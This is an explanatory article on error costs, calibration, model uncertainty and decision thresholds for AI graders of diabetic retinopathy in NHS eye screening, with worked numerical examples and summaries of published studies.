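# Unequal error costs, model uncertainty and sensitivity targets in medical AI diagnosis

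## Diagnostic errors, screening and probabilistic classifiers

A diagnostic classifier is a procedure, today often a computer program, that sorts people into those who have a disease and those who do not. It may use a photograph, a scan or a blood test, and it can miss a disease that is present or raise a false alarm when there is none. These errors rarely do equal harm. A person whose eye disease goes unnoticed may go blind, while a person with a false alarm may spend an afternoon in a hospital clinic. Researchers study how to quantify that difference, how to build it into a program, and when a clinician should take over from the program. Health services face the same problem when they set minimum standards for a screening test.

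Screening tests people who have no symptoms. Most of them are healthy, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Eye screening for people with diabetes is a well-documented example. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 and over. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) puts the workload in England alone at more than 12 million retinal images a year, all of which people grade by eye.

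### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no test

In a hypothetical screening of 1,000 people, 125 have the disease. The test finds most of them but also wrongly flags some of the other 875.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 110 true positives | 175 false positives | 285 |
| Test negative | 15 false negatives | 700 true negatives | 715 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

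A false negative, or missed case, is a person with the disease whom the test classifies as healthy. A false positive, or false alarm, is a person without the disease whom the test classifies as diseased. Prevalence is the share of tested people who have the disease, here 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%. This figure is realistic. In the two years of North East London screening that Rudnicka and colleagues analysed, about one in eight visits with gradable photographs ended in a grade serious enough for referral.

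Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 110 of 125, or 88%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 700 of 875, or 80%. Each figure comes from a single column of the table, so in principle neither depends on how common the disease is.

A patient holding a letter with a positive result wants to know something else, namely how likely the disease now is. The answer comes from the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, 110 of 285 or 39%, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, 700 of 715 or 98%. In general, with prevalence *p*,

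positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Unlike sensitivity and specificity, positive predictive value changes with prevalence. If only 25 of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same test would find 22 of them and produce 195 false positives, and the value would drop to 10%. Low values are normal in screening. Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight commercial grading systems on the London photographs and obtained positive predictive values between 17% and 47%, with negative predictive values all above 96%.

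Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is the most familiar measure but a poor guide here. The test in the table gives correct results for 810 people, an accuracy of 81%. Labelling everyone healthy would be correct for 875 people, an accuracy of 87.5%, but would miss every case. Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, and healthy people's results dominate the total because they outnumber the sick by seven to one.

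### Diabetic retinopathy and the English grades

High blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In background retinopathy, the vessels develop tiny bulges, called microaneurysms, which may leak a little blood but usually don't affect eyesight. In pre-proliferative retinopathy, the damage and bleeding are more widespread. In proliferative retinopathy, parts of the retina no longer get enough blood, so the eye grows new, fragile vessels that bleed and scar, and can pull the retina off the back of the eye. In diabetic maculopathy, which can accompany any stage of retinopathy, leakage near the macula, the central part of the retina used for fine vision, causes swelling and blurred sight.

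Screening is useful because treatment works best before the patient notices any symptoms. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), 33.8% of people with diabetes aged 12 and over in the UK had some retinopathy in 2017, and 12.3% had a form that threatened their sight.

English graders give each eye an R grade for retinopathy and an M grade for maculopathy, and what happens to the patient depends on the worse eye. Graders tick the individual signs they see, and software converts the ticks into a grade by fixed rules. The signs below are a selection from their *Features-based grading outcomes guidance* (2025).

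| Grade | Signs that lead to it | Referable | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no retinopathy | None | No | Routine recall |
| R1, background | Any microaneurysm or haemorrhage | No | Routine recall |
| R2L, pre-proliferative, lower risk | Eight or more blot haemorrhages, or beaded veins in one quarter of the retina | Yes | Digital surveillance |
| R2H, pre-proliferative, higher risk | Beaded veins in two or more quarters, or more than 20 haemorrhages or microaneurysms in every quarter | Yes | Hospital, routine |
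| R3S, proliferative, treated and stable | Laser scars without new activity | Yes | Digital surveillance |
| R3A, proliferative, active | New vessels, or fresh bleeding in front of the retina | Yes | Hospital, urgent |
| M0, no maculopathy | No M1 sign | No | Depends on the R grade |
| M1, maculopathy | Among others, fatty deposits close to the centre of the macula | Yes | Surveillance or hospital, by risk |

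Referable diabetic retinopathy means R2, R3 or M1 in either eye, so an eye graded R1 is referable only if it is also graded M1. Grade U is for photographs too poor to assess. Many patients with referable retinopathy go to digital surveillance instead of a hospital appointment, and screening staff photograph them again every three to six months.

The line between grades R1 and R2 follows the risk that the disease will get worse. The *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* grading definitions (2025) match the English grades to the scale of the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study. The chance of developing proliferative disease within a year is 6.2% for the more advanced eyes within R1, 11.3% for eyes that have just reached R2, and 20.7% for eyes one step further up the scale.

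Of the 24,479 referable cases in the London data, 18,620 were background retinopathy with maculopathy (R1M1), and only 1,978 were proliferative. A system's sensitivity for referable disease therefore depends mostly on how well it detects early maculopathy, and two systems with the same sensitivity may miss very different patients.

Definitions of disease also vary between datasets. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) used photographs that experts had graded from 0 to 4 for retinopathy, and counted grades 2 to 4 (moderate or worse) as disease. That scale does not grade the macula separately, so a patient with mild retinopathy and maculopathy, the typical English referral, could be classed as healthy. A sensitivity measured under one scheme should therefore not be applied to the other without checking what each counts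 as disease.

### The path of an image through the graders

At the screening visit, staff widen the pupils with drops and take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A primary grader looks at every set. If this grader finds no disease, the patient usually waits for the next screening invitation. A secondary grader, who cannot see the first grade, checks all sets graded R1, R2 or M1 and a random 10% of those graded as having no disease. If the two graders disagree, an arbitration grader, who can see both earlier grades, decides the final grade.

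The clinical lead, or a senior grader under the lead's supervision, then reviews all referable disease and decides whether each patient goes to surveillance or to hospital. In NHS England's pathway diagrams (2023), image sets that the primary grader marks as R3 or ungradable go straight to this referral outcome grader, who may also do the arbitration grader's job.

Patients without referable disease come back after 12 months. Since October 2023, those with no sign of retinopathy at two consecutive tests wait 24 months, under the policy in *Diabetic eye screening intervals extended for people at lowest risk* (2024). The next round of photographs can therefore correct a false negative, but the patient may miss a year or two of treatment.

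The pathway also affects how researchers measure error. Sensitivity and specificity require a reference standard, a verdict treated as the truth, and in English studies this is normally the final human grade. But about 90% of the sets that a primary grader marks as free of disease never reach a second person. The primary grader's verdict is then the final grade, so any disease that this grader misses is recorded as absent. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that this favours primary graders in any comparison with software. If a program correctly detects the missed disease, the result is counted as a false positive.

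### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most recent automated graders are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using photographs that people have already graded. For each new photograph, the network computes a single number, and a final formula converts it to a value between 0 and 1, which engineers interpret as the probability of disease.

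To turn a predicted probability into a decision, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the probability above which the system calls a case positive. The table below shows an invented network's results at three thresholds for the same 1,000 people as before. The middle row is the test from the first table.

| Threshold | Cases found, of 125 | Sensitivity | False alarms, of 875 | False positive rate | Accuracy |
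|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 90 | 72% | 35 | 4% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 110 | 88% | 175 | 20% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 120 | 96% | 350 | 40% | 64.5% |

Every row uses the same network with a different threshold. Lowering the threshold classifies more people as positive, both sick and healthy, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The number of false alarms per additional case found also rises. Lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 finds 20 more cases and adds 140 false alarms, or seven per additional case. Lowering it further to 0.05 finds another ten cases and adds 175 false alarms, or 17.5 per additional case. Accuracy is highest in the top row, where the network misses 35 cases.

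Each row is an operating point, the pair of sensitivity and specificity that a chosen threshold produces. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the network classifies nobody as positive, and ends at the top right, where it classifies everybody as positive. Random guessing would produce the diagonal between these corners, while a good network's curve bends towards the top left.

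Researchers often reduce the curve to the area beneath it, the AUC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect ranking. The AUC is convenient for comparing networks, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones no clinic would use. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* that a working service has to pick one operating point, and that performance at that point should inform the decision to adopt a system.

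### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its predicted probabilities agree with the observed frequencies of disease. For example, of the people it gives a probability of about 0.2, about 20% should have the disease. In the invented network's results, 160 people score between the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.30, and 20 of them (12.5%) have the disease. The network is calibrated in that range if their average score is 0.125, but it overstates their risk by a factor of two if the average is 0.25.

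A common summary is the expected calibration error. The analyst sorts the cases into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

expected calibration error = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average score − observed frequency|.

Ranking and calibration are separate properties of a classifier. Halving every score from a calibrated classifier makes the probabilities wrong but leaves the order of the patients, and therefore the ROC curve, unchanged. A program that gives everyone in the example a score of 0.125 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. Calibration is also easy to lose. A network calibrated where one person in eight has the disease will tend to overstate the risk in a clinic where one in forty has it.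 This may not matter much for a service that only ranks patients, but it matters a good deal when someone uses the probability to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

### Networks that express uncertainty

Ordinary training gives a neural network one value for each weight. Many other settings of the weights would have fitted the training photographs about as well, but they might give quite different answers on an unusual photograph. A Bayesian neural network accounts for this by averaging its predictions over many plausible settings.

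"Plausible" has an exact meaning here. Before training, the designer chooses a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give a posterior distribution, which favours the settings that explain the data well. The network's prediction for a new photograph is the average over that posterior. No one can compute this average exactly for a network of realistic size, so in practice one draws a number *S* of weight settings and averages the results:

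probability of disease ≈ (1/*S*) × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₛ),

where each *p* is the prediction under one setting. The posterior itself also needs an approximation. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, for instance an independent bell curve for every weight, and searches it for the member closest to the true posterior.

Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to estimate model uncertainty. Dropout was first used in training, where it switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same photograph through the network several times. Each pass has different units switched off, so it is in effect a slightly different network with its own answer. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed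 that this procedure approximates variational inference in a Bayesian neural network.

A deep ensemble gets varied predictions from several ordinary networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point, and averages them. Ensembles can also be combined with dropout. Band and colleagues used five dropout passes through each of three networks, which gave 15 predictions per photograph.

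Averaging often improves the ranking of patients as well, though not with every method. On photographs from the American collection EyePACS, Band and colleagues measured an AUC of 87.4% for an ordinary network, 91.4% with Monte Carlo dropout and 90.3% for an ensemble of three ordinary networks. Variational inference with independent bell curves reached only 83.3%, worse than the ordinary network. Whether a Bayesian method improves the ranking therefore depends on the approximation it uses.

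The predictive mean is the average of the predictions for one case. The predictive spread is a measure of how much those predictions differ, such as their standard deviation. For example, a model might make five passes over each of two photographs, predicting 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.51 for the first and 0.05, 0.95, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.45 for the second. The predictive mean is 0.50 in both cases, so a program that reported only the mean would treat them as identical. But the standard deviation is 0.01 for the first photograph and 0.35 for the second.

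In the first case, the sampled networks all give similarly uncertain predictions, perhaps because the photograph is blurred or shows a sign that expert graders would disagree about. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. More training data of the same kind will not remove it, though a sharper photograph might. In the second case, each network tends to give a confident prediction, but the predictions conflict. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Ideally, it appears when a photograph comes from an unfamiliar camera or shows a form of disease that was rare in the training data. Suitable new training examples can reduce it.

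Band and colleagues separate the two by means of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even chance):

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between them.

The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the last term, which measures disagreement between predictions, is the epistemic part. Both photographs have a total of 1 bit. Nearly all of it is aleatoric for the first photograph, while the second has about 0.58 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.42 of epistemic. An ordinary network makes a single prediction, so its disagreement term is always zero and it can express only aleatoric uncertainty.

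A prediction can be wrong even when the spread is small. All the passes in Monte Carlo dropout use a model trained once on one set of photographs. If those photographs contained no example of a particular sign of disease, every pass may miss it and give a similar wrong prediction.

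## Converting the costs of wrong diagnoses into utilities

The right decision threshold for a screening service depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A 15% chance of disease is enough to call a case positive if missing a case is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, but not if the two errors are equally bad.

### From two costs to one threshold

Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. These costs can represent money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. We assume for now that a correct diagnosis costs nothing, and we take C_FN and C_FP as given, since estimating them is a separate problem.

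The expected cost of a decision is its average cost over many patients with the same probability of disease, *p*. Calling such a patient positive is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, and calling the patient negative is a mistake only if the disease is there:

expected cost of calling positive = (1 − *p*) × C_FP

expected cost of calling negative = *p* × C_FN

Suppose 100 people each have a 15% chance of disease, and a missed case costs 10 while a false alarm costs 1. Calling everyone positive produces 85 false alarms on average, for a total cost of 85, while calling everyone negative misses 15 cases on average, for a total cost of 150. Calling everyone positive therefore has the lower expected cost, even though most of these people are healthy.

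In general, calling the case positive is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN. Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), and so

call the case positive when *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by C_FP turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + cost ratio), so only the ratio of the two costs matters. For each of four cost ratios, the table gives the threshold and the total cost of running the invented network from the previous section on its 1,000 people at each of its three thresholds. The unit is the cost of one false alarm.

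| Cost ratio | Threshold from the formula | Total cost at 0.30 | Total cost at 0.10 | Total cost at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 190 | 355 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 210 | 250 | 375 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 385 | 325 | 400 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3,535 | 1,675 | 850 |

As the cost ratio rises, the setting with the lowest cost among the three moves from 0.30 to 0.10 and then to 0.05. At a ratio of 100, even the 0.05 setting is barely better than calling all 1,000 people positive, which would cost 875.

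Prevalence enters the formula only through *p*, but it can reverse the purpose of a test. In this group 12.5% have the disease, which is already above the 9.1% threshold for a cost ratio of 10. Without any test, calling everyone positive would therefore cost less (875) than calling everyone healthy (1,250). The network reduces the cost to 325 because it classifies 715 people as healthy, of whom only 15 (2.1%) have the disease. At such a cost ratio, a screening test saves money and trouble mainly by identifying people who can safely go without further care.

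### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors had this rule before machine-learning researchers did. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. They worked with utilities, numbers that say how good an outcome is, where a cost says how bad it is. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the argument. The benefit of treatment, B, is the utility of treating a patient who has the disease minus the utility of leaving that patient untreated. The harm, H, is the utility of leaving a healthy patient untreated minus the utility of treating that patient. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

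1 / (1 + B/H).

This is the same formula, with the lost benefit as the cost of a false negative and the needless harm as the cost of a false positive. In screening, referral takes the place of treatment.

*A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, lists the model's strong assumptions: the patient has one illness or none, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor has to decide now. A follow-up to the model, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), relaxed the last assumption by adding the option of a further test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and tests first in between.

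Few clinicians have adopted the method. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, attribute this to the requirement that doctors put numbers on every cost beforehand. They suggest starting from the probability of disease, *p*, and calculating the cost ratio at which both decisions are equally good, (1 − *p*)/*p*. The doctor then only has to judge whether the actual ratio exceeds this threshold. For a patient with a 20% chance of disease, the threshold is 4, so treatment makes sense only if failing to treat is at least four times as bad as treating needlessly. In one of their cases, a healthy 40-year-old woman's urine test happens to show bacteria, and she has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics would make sense only if undertreatment were at least about 16 times as bad as overtreatment.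 Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is, and recommend waiting.

Other objections concern expected utility theory, on which the rule rests. The theory assumes that a person can rank all possible outcomes consistently and weigh them by their probabilities. Gouvernet and colleagues observe that people understand probabilities poorly and struggle to measure utilities, and they think the theory suits decisions about populations better than decisions about one patient. Setting a national screening threshold is a decision about a population, so it is one of the theory's better applications. Individual preferences still matter. If a patient minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the doctor assumed, a cost ratio of 10 falls to 5, and the threshold rises from 9.1% to 16.7%.

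### Elkan's statement and the trouble with cost tables

In machine learning, the standard reference is Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, who drops the assumption that correct diagnoses cost nothing. With a cost for each of the four outcomes, the threshold becomes

(C_FP − C_TN) / ((C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)),

where C_TN and C_TP are the costs of a true negative and a true positive. Each bracket compares two decisions about the same kind of person. The first is the extra cost of calling a healthy person diseased, and the second is the extra cost of calling a diseased person healthy. Elkan requires both differences to be positive. If a false alarm were somehow cheaper than a true negative, the best policy would be to call everyone positive and skip the test.

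It is easy to fill in such a table inconsistently, and Elkan's example is one that circulated with a public dataset of German loan applicants:

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Bank lends | 5 | 0 |

The entries measure the forgone profit and the lost principal from different baselines. Correct decisions cost nothing, a bad loan loses the principal of 5, and refusing a good customer forgoes a profit of 1. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whoever the applicant was, so both entries in the top row should be equal.

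Elkan shows the error by comparing two banks with four customers each. The first makes one good loan and one bad loan, and refuses one good customer and one bad one. It earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, a change of −4. The second makes four good loans and gains 4. The second bank is better off by 8, but the table puts their costs at 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. Elkan recommends recording benefits instead of costs and measuring all of them from the situation just before the decision. Both refusals then score 0, the good loan +1 and the bad loan −5.

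With either table, the bank should refuse a loan when the chance of default exceeds 1/6. The mistake added 1 to both entries in the "would repay" column, but this doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on differences within a column. It does make the total costs wrong, which matters when comparing them between two groups of customers or two screening programmes.

An inconsistency in only one entry of a column changes decisions. Suppose a hospital appointment costs 100 and a delay in treatment costs a patient with eye disease 200. An analyst who enters 100 for a false positive, 200 for a false negative and 0 for both correct diagnoses gets a threshold of 100/300, or 33%. But patients with the disease also attend the appointment. If the analyst enters 100 for true positives, a missed case is only 100 worse than a detected one, and the threshold rises to 50%. The short formula with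 two costs is therefore safe only if each cost is the extra cost of the error over the correct decision for the same patient.

Using a single cost for all missed cases is also a simplification. Elkan notes that the cost of approving a fraudulent card payment depends on the size of the payment. Similarly, missing active proliferative retinopathy is worse than missing early maculopathy, although each counts as one missed referable case. The right threshold depends on the average cost of missing referable patients whose scores lie close to it. Early disease probably tends to get lower scores than advanced disease. If so, that average is smaller than the average over all referable patients, and the right threshold is somewhat higher than a programme-wide cost figure would suggest.

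Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a related problem. The classic model assumes that utilities do not depend on the probability of disease. This assumption fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. The risk of the event then enters both the probability and the utilities, so the analyst counts it twice. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues set the threshold at the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. The classic formula suits referable retinopathy, which is already visible in the photograph, but a program that predicted future sight loss would need the other formula.

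### Three diagnoses and a table of utilities

With more than two possible diagnoses, a single threshold no longer describes the decision, but the same principle applies. For each diagnosis, the analyst multiplies its utility under each possible true condition by the probability of that condition, then adds the results to get the expected utility. The best diagnosis is the one with the highest expected utility.

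Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an invented diabetes clinic, where a network uses three simulated blood tests to classify patients as healthy, mildly ill or severely ill. They assign a cost in pounds to each wrong diagnosis and convert it to a utility between 0 and 2. Their figures follow the formula

utility = 2 − cost/50.

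Each cell below gives the cost and then the utility.

| Diagnosis | Truly healthy | Truly mild | Truly severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | £0 → 2.0 | £50 → 1.0 | £100 → 0.0 |
| Mild | £40 → 1.2 | £0 → 2.0 | £35 → 1.3 |
| Severe | £45 → 1.1 | £30 → 1.4 | £0 → 2.0 |

The worst outcome is to send a severely ill patient home as healthy. Suppose now that the network gives a patient a probability of 0.55 of being healthy, 0.25 of mild disease and 0.20 of severe disease. The expected utilities are

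healthy: 0.55 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.20 × 0.0 = 1.350

mild: 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.20 × 1.3 = 1.420

severe: 0.55 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.20 × 2.0 = 1.355

The rule chooses "mild", although the patient is more than twice as likely to be healthy as to have the mild condition. Even "severe", the least likely condition, scores slightly better than "healthy". "Mild" scores best because it costs at most £40 if wrong, while "healthy" can cost £100.

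Since Cobb and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network, the probabilities in this sum are predictive means. Computing the expected utility for each sampled setting of the weights and then averaging would give the same result, because expected utility is a weighted sum of the probabilities. The predictive spread therefore does not affect which diagnosis the rule picks. The two photographs in the previous section, which both have a predictive mean of 0.50 but very different spreads, would get the same diagnosis under any table of costs. Spread can affect the outcome only if the service has another option, such as deferring to a human reader.

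If a patient must be either healthy or severely ill, a false alarm costs £45 and a missed case £100, which gives a cost ratio of 2.2 and a threshold of 45/145, or 31%. Between healthy and mild, the threshold is 40/90, or 44%, close to the 50% that equal costs would give. Yet Cobb and colleagues write in their introduction that a false positive may cost orders of magnitude less than a false negative. A difference of one order of magnitude would put the threshold at 9.1%, and two would put it at 1%. Their table is a teaching example, and they call the utility "rather arbitrary". They expect that in real applications the values will often follow from requirements set by health organisations, and mention the NHS thresholds for sensitivity and specificity. But those standards limit error rates and don't specify costs, so someone would first have to work out what costs they imply.

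### Which changes to the utilities matter

The scale from 0 to 2 has no significance of its own. Multiply every utility by a positive number *a* and add a constant *b*, and each expected utility changes from EU to

*a* × EU + *b*,

because the probabilities add up to 1. All the diagnoses move together and their order stays the same. The pounds in the table are themselves such a rescaling with the sign reversed. The expected costs for the patient above are £32.50 for "healthy", £29.00 for "mild" and £32.25 for "severe", so the diagnosis with the highest expected utility is also the one with the lowest expected cost. Elkan describes multiplication as a change of currency and addition as a change of baseline. With two classes, these freedoms and the freedom to shift a single column leave just one number that affects decisions, the cost ratio.

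Cobb and colleagues keep their utilities non-negative because their training method takes the logarithm of an expected utility. Negative utilities would work just as well for choosing a diagnosis from given probabilities.

Changing the spacing between utilities, however, can change the diagnosis. Squaring every utility in the table keeps all nine outcomes in the same order from best to worst, but for the same patient the expected values become 2.45 for "healthy", 2.13 for "mild" and 1.96 for "severe", so the diagnosis changes to "healthy". Whoever fills in the table therefore has to not only rank the outcomes but also say how much worse one error is than another.

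### When the probabilities are wrong

The derivation assumes that *p* is the real frequency of disease among patients with that score. If the network is miscalibrated, a correct cost table can still lead to the wrong decision.

Suppose a miscalibrated version of the invented network gives a score of 0.25 to all 160 people between its thresholds of 0.10 and 0.30, of whom 20 (12.5%) have the disease. With a cost ratio of 5, the threshold is 16.7%, so the system classifies all 160 as positive, producing 140 false alarms at a cost of 140. Their real risk of 12.5% is below the threshold, and classifying them all as negative would miss 20 cases at a cost of 20 × 5 = 100. The miscalibration therefore adds 40 units of cost, or 0.25 per person.

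Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive this loss in general. When miscalibration puts a group of patients on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss per patient is

(C_FP + C_FN) × |observed frequency of disease − threshold|.

Here the loss is 6 × |0.125 − 0.167| = 0.25, as before. When the score and the observed frequency lie on the same side of the threshold, the loss is zero. At a cost ratio of 10, both 0.25 and 0.125 exceed the threshold of 9.1%, so the system makes the right decision even though its probability is wrong. At a ratio of 2, both lie below the threshold of 33%, and the decision is again right. This miscalibration causes a loss only for cost ratios between 3 and 7.

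A network can thus support good decisions without being well calibrated everywhere. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that it only has to place patients on the correct side of the threshold. A service that is unsure of its error costs, or of the prevalence it will meet, needs good calibration across a range of thresholds. A low expected calibration error does not guarantee accurate probabilities in that range, and a high one may come from scores far outside it.

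*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) proves that using a model is better than calling everyone negative exactly when the observed frequency of disease among the patients it calls positive exceeds the threshold. It also proves that using the model is better than calling everyone positive exactly when the frequency among the patients it calls negative is below the threshold. A programme can check both conditions directly. They apply the two-class rule to a group instead of a person. Overestimated risks tend to break the first condition because they add healthy people to the positive group, and underestimated risks tend to break the second.

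If higher scores go with higher risk, the service can make either of two equivalent repairs. It can correct the scores to match observed frequencies and keep the threshold from the cost formula, or it can keep the scores and move the threshold to the score at which the observed frequency equals the cost-based value. Both repairs need a set of cases with known diagnoses. Correction can work well on familiar data. In *CalibCause*, Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of a retinopathy grader on photographs from three public collections. All five were overconfident, with expected calibration errors between 0.17 and 0.27. Fitting a scale factor and an offset for each grade on separate photographs from the same collections reduced the errors to between 0.025 and 0.036.

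Neither repair recovers information that the score lacks. Suppose 80 of the 160 people have a real risk of 2.5% and the other 80 have a real risk of 22.5%, but all have a perfectly calibrated score of 0.125. At a cost ratio of 5, the system calls everyone negative, for a total cost of 100. A better model that could distinguish the two groups would call the higher-risk group positive, producing 62 false alarms and 2 missed cases, for a total cost of 72. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation hidden behind a shared score the grouping loss, and no choice of threshold removes the cost it causes.

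### Moving a network to another population

A model's scores can be corrected exactly for a change in prevalence if people with the disease look the same in both places, and so do people without it. The correction multiplies the odds of disease, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. Elkan proves a version of this result, and Flores and colleagues build it into their evaluation method. If a network moves from a clinic with a prevalence of one in eight to one with a prevalence of one in forty, the factor is (1/39)/(1/7), or about 0.18. A score of 0.20 means odds of 0.25, which fall to 0.045, a probability of 4.3%. With a cost ratio of 10, the threshold is 9.1%, so the first clinic should call this patient positive and the second should not. If the second clinic keeps the raw scores, it has to raise its threshold to 36%.

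In *ORDER-DR*, Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a retinopathy grader on an Indian collection called APTOS, then ran it unchanged on another public collection, Messidor-2. They set one threshold to target 99% sensitivity, and it averaged 0.014 over three training runs. They did not derive this threshold from costs, but as a cost-based threshold it would correspond to a cost ratio of about 70. At that ratio, clearing a group of photographs makes sense only if fewer than 1.4% of them show referable disease.

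The grader passed on fresh APTOS photographs, where about 1.1% of the images it cleared were referable, but on Messidor-2 that share rose to about 11%. There it missed 147 of 457 referable images on average, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.049 to 0.160. At a cost ratio of 70, those misses would cost about 10,300 units. Calling the cleared images positive would have added only about 1,100 false alarms, so referring everyone in Messidor-2 would have cost far less than using the grader at this threshold. The ratio of 70 is only a rough guide because the threshold varied considerably between the three runs, but that variation is too small to explain the difference in cost.

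Prevalence doesn't explain the low scores either. About 40% of the APTOS test images were referable, compared with 26% in Messidor-2. Correcting for the lower prevalence would have further reduced scores that were already much too low. The images or the grading must have differed in other ways, and a service can detect that only with its own graded photographs.

A small number of labelled photographs from a new collection can improve a model's grading of it. Sulman and colleagues withheld one of their three collections from training and then tested their full model on it. Agreement with the human grades was 0.524, where 1 is perfect. Resetting the thresholds between grades with 200 labelled photographs from that collection raised agreement to 0.597. A version trained on photographs from all three collections reached 0.746, so resetting the thresholds closed about a third of the gap.

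## How much worse a missed case is than a false alarm

The threshold formula requires a cost ratio. Researchers have estimated it from the records of patients treated late, economic models, surveys of patients and clinicians, and scores that specialists assign to each possible error. Their estimates of how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case range from 6 to more than 4,000, partly because the studies define missed cases and false alarms differently.

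### What a late diagnosis does to sight

Most people whose referable retinopathy goes unnoticed lose no sight within a year. About 11% of eyes that have just reached grade R2 develop proliferative disease in the next 12 months. Laser treatment halves the risk of severe vision loss in these eyes once they develop proliferative disease, according to *Impact of Prior Diabetic Retinal Screening on Hospitalization and Ophthalmic Follow-Up*.

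Swelling at the centre of the macula can do damage sooner. *REal-world treatment outcomes after delayed intRavitreal therapy in center-involving diabetic macular edema* compares 94 eyes that received injections early with 15 that received them about 31 weeks after a doctor advised treatment. After a year, 19% of the early group and 53% of the late group had lost at least five letters (one line) on an eye chart. The late group is small, and its patients chose to wait, mostly because they still saw well.

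Evidence from the pandemic is weaker. In *Short- and Long-Term Visual Outcomes in Patients Receiving Intravitreal Injections*, retinopathy patients who missed an appointment averaged 118 days between visits, against 52 for those who came on time. Those who missed an appointment lost more visual acuity on average, but the difference in the share who lost six or more letters (27.9% against 24.1%) could be due to chance. All these patients were already ill enough to need injections. A delay probably does less harm in early maculopathy, which is the usual reason for referral in England and often needs only surveillance.

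Finding a case helps only if treatment follows. *Loss to Follow-Up in Patients With Proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy* (Huang, Naidu et al., 2024) reports that 17% of 2,961 patients under treatment for proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema dropped out of care. *Long-Term Outcomes of Same Patient Eyes Treated with Pars Plana Vitrectomy* reports that a third of eyes treated with injections and then lost to follow-up go on to a retinal detachment. The harm from a missed case is the lost benefit of detection, so it is smaller where many patients drop out.

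Repeat screening further reduces the harm from a missed case, because it limits the delay to a year or two for patients who attend. If misses were independent, a test with 88% sensitivity would miss the same patient twice in a row only 1.4% of the time. But software will often repeat its mistake on a similar photograph, unless the disease has progressed and become easier to see.

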